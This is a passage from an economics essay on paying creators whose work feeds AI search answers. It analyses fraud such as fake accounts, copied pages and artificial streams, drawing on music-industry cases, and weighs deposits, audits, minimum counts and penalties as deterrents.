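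In *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give operators more reason to pay creators. In their model, overviews take readers from creators, who then put less effort into their work, and users eventually leave. Using real click data, they find that overviews reduce a search engine's long-term profit, and that citing or paying creators can raise it in a range of realistic scenarios. An operator that looks only at short-term profit would see little of that benefit.

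### Facts that others repeat

Copyright protects wording but not facts, so any outlet can report what another has found. Suppose an investigation costs $5,000, and AI answers that use its findings bring in $8,000 for the outlets that report them. If the investigating outlet were the only source, it would make a $3,000 profit. If one other outlet repeats the findings and the two split the payment equally, the investigating outlet gets $4,000 and loses $1,000. With 22 outlets, each gets about $364. An outlet that expects this won't start the investigation, and readers lose a story worth $3,000 more than it would have cost.

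A head start helps if enough questions come early. If 21 other outlets repeat the story, the first outlet would need about 61% of the money to come from questions asked before the others published. That is possible for a scandal that everyone asks about on the first day, but not for a report on a town's water supply that people look up for years.

Payment rules that ignore cost can't make up for the higher cost of original work. *Compensation Design* (2026) argues for rules that treat equal contributors equally and pay only for usefulness that the platform can observe, because schemes that ask people about their costs are often impractical at scale. It also notes that contributors take part only if the payment exceeds their private cost. The payment easily exceeds that cost for an outlet that repeats a story in ten minutes, but it may not for the outlet that found the story.

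Giving the whole payment to the first publisher would restore the $3,000 profit, if the operator could establish who was first, but it would also start a race. Suppose the investigation cost $3,000 instead, and two outlets each had an even chance of finishing first. Each would expect to make $1,000, so both would start. They would spend $6,000 on a story one could have produced for half as much, and whichever stopped to check its facts would probably lose. Because the second outlet would get nothing, it would also have no reason to confirm the story once the first had published.

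### Value that appears later

Some work earns nothing for years. A gardener might record which weeds survive a new herbicide, but people might not ask about them until resistance spreads. Monthly pools pay sources based on that month's questions, so the gardener has to wait and may never be paid.

Suppose the record will earn $20 a month for five years, starting three years from now. That totals $1,200, but to a producer who discounts the future at 1% a month it is worth about $628 today. The producer would therefore not do the work if it cost $800, although it would eventually earn more than that. The payment scheme also has to last. The advertising behind Perplexity's first publisher programme will have lasted about two years, so a page that needed three years to find readers would have earned nothing from it.

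An operator, or the intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose, could pay for such work in advance, as book publishers pay authors. A fixed payment would remove the producer's risk, and by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning it would not encourage the producer to focus on the score. But someone would have to choose which work to fund before anyone knew its value. Dai and colleagues assume that their intermediary already knows how original each contribution is and what it will be worth in the long run, and describe obtaining that information as a central difficulty.

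## Screening, audits and penalties

When a payment formula leaves cheating profitable, the operator can verify producers' identities, set minimum counts, hold back payments, conduct audits and impose fines. Music services and collecting societies, which gather royalties on behalf of many authors, have used most of these controls for years. How strict the controls need to be depends on how much a cheater could gain.

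### How often an operator must catch a cheat

Suppose a cheat spends *F* and collects *G* if nobody notices. With probability *q* the operator notices before paying, keeps *G* and also takes a penalty *D*. The cheat's expected profit is

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *F* − *q* × *D*

Cheating therefore stops paying once

*q* ≥ (*G* − *F*) ÷ (*G* + *D*)

In Example 1, a fake account that pays a $5 fee and triggers 2,000 citations collects $191 under the pro-rata rule. With no penalty, the operator has to catch more than 97% of such accounts before payout to make the fraud unprofitable. If every producer has paid a $200 deposit that the operator can seize, catching about 48% is enough.

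| Payment to the fake account | Citations needed | Detection needed, no deposit | Detection needed, $200 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| $50 | 510 | 90% | 18% |
| $191 | 2,000 | 97% | 48% |
| $1,000 | 13,300 | 99.5% | 83% |

Deposits are most effective against small frauds, so an operator that takes deposits can audit small payments rarely and large ones often. Purely random audits are much less effective. If auditors examine a tenth of producers each month and never miss a fraud, deterring the account with 2,000 citations requires a $1,666 deposit.

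Clawback, or taking money back after payment, at best returns the cheat to the starting point, so it adds no penalty (*D* = 0). Michael Smith's forfeiture worked the same way, so his real punishment was the 18-month prison sentence. Cooke reports that the music industry welcomed the sentence and wants stronger deterrents.

Delaying payment gives the operator more time to detect fraud. If it catches a fifth of active frauds each month, it catches 49% over three months. A three-month delay and the $200 deposit are then just enough to deter someone who cheats for one month and stops. Someone who cheats every month can lose the deposit only once and would still make $263 on average. Deterring that person takes a seven-month delay with the deposit, or a 17-month delay without it.

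### Checking who gets paid

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which cut off Smith's songwriting royalties, may require people who register to give a legal name, a date of birth, and bank and tax details (*Portal Terms of Use*, 2026). Checks like these make it harder for one publisher to pose as several. An operator needs to know which pages share an owner before it can treat them as one source.

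Checks on producers would not have kept Smith out, because he was a real musician with a small catalogue. The false names were on his listener accounts. According to the US Department of Justice, he told an accomplice who was opening accounts to "make up names and addresses", and said that family members should match and everyone should be over 18. So under the pro-rata rule, an operator has to verify subscribers as well as producers. Subscribers' identities matter less under the per-user rule, because an account can't earn its owner more than it paid in.

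An operator can go further and admit only publishers its staff have approved. That makes a false identity harder to create, since a cheat needs a site with a believable history. It also shuts out honest newcomers and sites too small to be worth reviewing. A $50 review costs more than two years of payments to a site that earns $2 a month.

### Minimum counts

Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn a share of the recorded-music royalty pool. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* adds that a track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which the company keeps secret to make the rule harder to game. VUT, Germany's association of independent music companies, puts the number at 50. Tracks below the threshold still earn royalties for their songwriters, according to RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming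 royalties*.

Spotify mainly cites transaction costs to justify paying no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 annual streams. Its *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* puts these tracks at about 0.5% of streams and their average income at 2 cents a month. Distributors usually set a minimum payout of $2 to $50, and banks charge $1 to $20. At 2 cents a month, a track would need more than eight years to reach the lowest minimum of $2.

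That argument works for someone with one track but is weak for someone with many. Twelve songs with 900 plays each earn nothing from 10,800 total plays, while one song with 1,000 plays earns royalties. Musosoup's *Spotify Accused of Using New Streaming Policy to Reduce Indie Artist Royalties* estimates that 175.5 million tracks fell below the threshold by early 2024 and lost £47 million, or about 27p each. Musosoup sells services to musicians, but Spotify's own figures imply a similar total, since 0.5% of a pool of more than $10 billion is more than $50 million. The money stays in the pool and goes to tracks above the threshold.

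The threshold does little against a large fraud. Smith's 2017 plan called for 661,440 plays a day, enough to lift about 241,000 songs past 1,000 plays in a year, and his 1,040 accounts would have met a minimum of 50 listeners. In Example 1, suppose the operator pays only producers whose pages it cites to at least 50 subscribers. A cheat needs 50 accounts, which cost $250 a month. If each account generates 2,000 citations, the cheat collects $3,000 under the pro-rata rule. The minimum only sets the smallest size at which fraud is profitable, and it denies payment to a specialist site with 40 devoted readers.

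VG WORT, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, has a more elaborate system for online texts. It distributes money from a levy on devices and storage media used for copying, and gives publishers a counting mark to place on each page. VG WORT's *Verteilungsplan* (2026) requires a text to have at least 1,800 characters and a minimum number of visits from Germany in a calendar year. Visits that the author or publisher caused, even indirectly, don't count. *Information zur geplanten METIS Reform* (2025) gives the minimum as 1,500 visits. The members adopted the reform in May 2025, and the current plan governs payments from 2028. The plan will also apply these rules to part of what companies and public authorities pay to use texts with AI.

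VG WORT pays the same amount for every text that reaches the minimum of 1,500 visits, apart from a 20% bonus at 15 times the minimum and 40% at 150 times. Millions of fake visits to a text that already qualifies would therefore add at most 40% to its payment. But a text earns nothing until it reaches the minimum, so the owner of a page with 1,400 visits has a strong reason to fake another hundred. A flat sum per text also rewards cutting a 3,600-character article in half, if enough readers open both parts. Posting one text on several sites gains nothing, because VG WORT pays each author or publisher only once for it.

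The plan makes exceptions for work that a plain threshold would exclude. Authors can claim for up to 50 short poems a year, visits behind a paywall count three times, and long texts in registered publications need only a quarter of the usual visits. No exception covers a page that people read only through an AI answer. If a page with 2,000 visits a year loses 40% of them to AI summaries, it falls to 1,200 visits and earns nothing, however often answer engines use it. An operator that adopted the system would have to count uses in answers.

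VG WORT also caps individual payments. An author can receive at most 0.1% of the authors' total and a publisher at most 10% of the publishers' total, and any excess is carried into the next period. A cap reduces *G*, so the operator needs to catch a smaller share of cheats. If no producer in Example 1 could earn more than $40 a month, the operator would have to catch 88% of fake accounts without a deposit and 15% with one. But an honest site with 1,000 citations would lose $60 of its $100, and a cheat could collect up to the cap under each of several unconnected names.

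### Labelling AI-made work

The French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated songs since early 2025 and began labelling them that June, according to Deezer (2025). It also keeps them out of its recommendations. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer removed the songs from automated and edited playlists to see how many people still played them, and concluded that about 70% of the plays were fraudulent.

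By August 2025 Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives 60,000 a day for January 2026, and Deezer reported nearly 90,000 in October. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays. VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* attributes this to Deezer's detection and labels, although songs by unknown artists rarely find many listeners anyway.

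On Deezer in 2025, up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the catalogue. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent plays it detects. Banning AI tracks would, by itself, leave most of the fraud in place. If AI tracks make up 1–3% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for between a tenth and a third of all fraudulent plays. The rest go to tracks that Deezer hasn't identified as fully AI-generated.

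Answer engines can't easily copy Deezer's approach. Deezer listeners can still search for an AI song, and those plays can still earn money, but readers of AI answers don't choose the sources, so a page that the engine stops retrieving earns nothing. AI authorship is also weaker evidence against a text than against a song nobody seems to play, because the text may report real work, as when a gardener uses a language model to tidy up notes from a weed-killer trial.

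### Penalties, mistakes and appeals

In November 2023 Spotify announced that from early 2024 it would charge labels and distributors for each track with flagrant artificial streaming (CMU, 2023). A charge per track counters Smith's method of spreading plays thinly across many songs. At the 0.3 cents a play he appears to have earned, 1,000 fake plays of one song bring in $3. If the charge were $10, faking those plays would become unprofitable once Spotify caught about 23% of such songs, even if the accounts were free.

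Because distributors pay these charges, they have a reason to check their clients. Under its *Anti-Fraud Policy*, Absolute Label Services removes the content and issues a warning at the first offence, gives a final warning at the second, and blocks the account at the third. The company can then hold royalties for up to five years. A blocked client has five working days to provide proof such as identity documents or contracts.

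Screening can also catch innocent producers, and the rarer fraud is, the larger the share of flagged uses that are honest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake uses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. At Deezer's overall fraud rate of 8%, about 11% of flagged uses would be honest. If only 1% of uses were fake, more than half of flagged uses would be honest.

Appeals are hard to judge because guilty and innocent people can make the same case. When a streaming platform accused Smith in 2019, he replied that he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate" and that nobody had shown him any proof. He was lying, but a musician who had bought promotion in good faith could have written the same letter. Disclosing the evidence would help that musician but also teach cheats what to avoid.

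Penalties also give competitors a new way to attack each other. A competitor can open a $5 account, use it to ask for a rival's pages all day, and get the rival's $200 deposit seized. The operator should therefore cancel suspicious uses, but take the deposit only with evidence that the producer controlled the accounts. Smith left such evidence when he paid for his fake accounts with cards that he funded from his royalties, but prosecutors can obtain bank records much more easily than an answer engine can.

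Someone caught cheating by one payer can keep cheating others. Music Business Worldwide quotes the MLC as saying that it identified Smith's fraud early. The MLC says its first royalty payments went out in April 2021, so it could have paid Smith for at most about two years, but his scheme continued after the MLC stopped paying him. In March 2023 he was still promising a distributor that he would not cheat. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, which includes streaming services and distributors, tries to coordinate the industry's response. If answer engines shared a blacklist, a fraudster would find it harder to move on, but one mistaken entry could cost an honest site its income from all of them.

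Paying interest makes a wrongful hold much less harmful. The Trichordist's *Copyright Office Authorized a Star Chamber at the MLC*, a hostile account, quotes official guidance that the MLC can hold royalties while it investigates a work whose copyright status it doubts, but should pay them with interest if the work qualifies. The MLC also gives members seven days to object when it removes a registration or suspends their access, which is short for someone who publishes as a hobby.

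### A complete scheme

An operator could combine these controls with the better payment rules, as follows.

- **Division.** The operator divides 80% of each subscriber's fee among the paid sources behind that subscriber's answers, in proportion to their MaxShapley scores. Its own pages earn nothing.
- **Ownership.** Producers prove who they are. Pages with the same owner count as one source, with the best support that any of them gives to each point.
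- **Deposit.** Each owner lodges $200 with an independent body, which costs about $2 a month if money is worth 1% a month.
- **Audits.** The operator holds payments for three months. Independent auditors check producers, especially the highest earners, and the operator's own records.

The table tests it against cheats in Examples 1 and 2. For cheats that work through ordinary answers, the figures are based on 1,000 such answers a month, each worth 30 cents to its sources. The last column applies the detection formula with the $200 deposit.

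| Attack | Monthly profit without the controls | Monthly profit under the scheme, if nobody audits | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot owner opens a fake account with 2,000 citations | $186 | Loses at least $1 | None |
| Copier posts page B twice under one name | $18 | $0 | None |
| Copier posts it under a false second owner | $18 | $16 | 7% |
| Stranger rewrites page B | $35 | $33 | 14% |
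| Optimiser rewords page B to raise its score | $26 | $26 | No rule broken |
| Optimiser adds an invented statistic to page B | $91 | $91 | 31% |
| Bot owner hijacks 100 real subscribers' accounts | About $3,300 | About $400 | 67% |

Per-user division stops paid fake accounts even if the operator doesn't detect them, provided that the operator divides the fee it actually received. Hijacked accounts are harder to deter because the subscribers, not the thief, pay the fees. The rule limits the damage to $4 per subscriber, but the deposit is too small to deter a theft on this scale. An account that asks thousands of questions overnight should be easy to spot, though, and the operator can cancel those questions without proving who sent them.

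Counting all of an owner's pages as one source stops the owner from gaining by openly copying a page. To hide the copy, the owner needs another verified identity and a second deposit. At 1.8 cents of extra pay per answer, the copy has to appear in about 113 answers a month to cover the cost of that deposit. This defence fails against a stranger who rewrites B, because the two pages have different owners. The stranger can also rewrite thousands of other pages on the same $200 deposit. Auditors would need to prove copying in 14% of cases, which is difficult because a careful rewrite leaves little evidence.

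Audits work best against the invented statistic, because a checker can ask for the trial behind the number. A publisher with no records may lose its deposit. Audits work less well against rewording, because a publisher who makes true advice easier for a model to score has broken no rule. The $26 comes mostly out of A's pay, and every producer has a reason to reword.

The operator should post a separate deposit against its own cheating. Hiding 200 of its 1,000 subscribers would gain it $800 a month, as much as inflating the citation total, so the penalty should also be more than $9,600 if auditors check one month in twelve. There is a precedent in music, where The MLC has notified streaming services that it intends to audit their royalty payments. Auditors can compare the subscriber count with bank records, but they would struggle to show that the operator's search ranking favours a partner's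 site, so audits would not stop that kind of steering. Forfeited deposits should go to neither the operator nor the auditors, because whoever received them would gain from finding fraud.

### What the scheme costs honest producers

Even when the controls work, they cost honest producers money. Suppose money is worth 1% a month, the operator pays no interest on held payments, and the auditors punish one honest producer in 500 each month. A punished producer loses the deposit and three months of held payments.

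| Earnings per month | Deposit | Three-month delay | Wrongful penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.00 | $0.15 | $0.43 | $2.58 (52%) |
| $20 | $2.00 | $0.59 | $0.52 | $3.11 (16%) |
| $100 | $2.00 | $2.94 | $1.00 | $5.94 (6%) |
| $1,000 | $2.00 | $29.41 | $6.40 | $37.81 (4%) |

A site that earns less than about $2.50 a month, or 25 citations at the average rate in Example 1, would lose money by joining. Paying interest on held payments would eliminate the costs in the delay column but would barely help the smallest sites, whose main cost is the deposit.

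The operator could waive the deposit for sources that earn below some threshold, but cheats would then divide their work among many small accounts. The waiver is safe only if a false identity costs more than a cheat can earn with it before the auditors find it. If an account can earn $10 a month without a deposit and goes undetected for six months, a convincing false identity has to cost more than $60.

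Small sites could also join through an association that checks its members and pays one deposit for all of them, much as music distributors take responsibility for their artists. If 100 sites shared a $2,000 deposit, each would tie up $20 at a cost of 20 cents a month. A member that cheated would put the others' money at risk, so the association would have good reason to reject sites it couldn't vouch for, including some honest ones.
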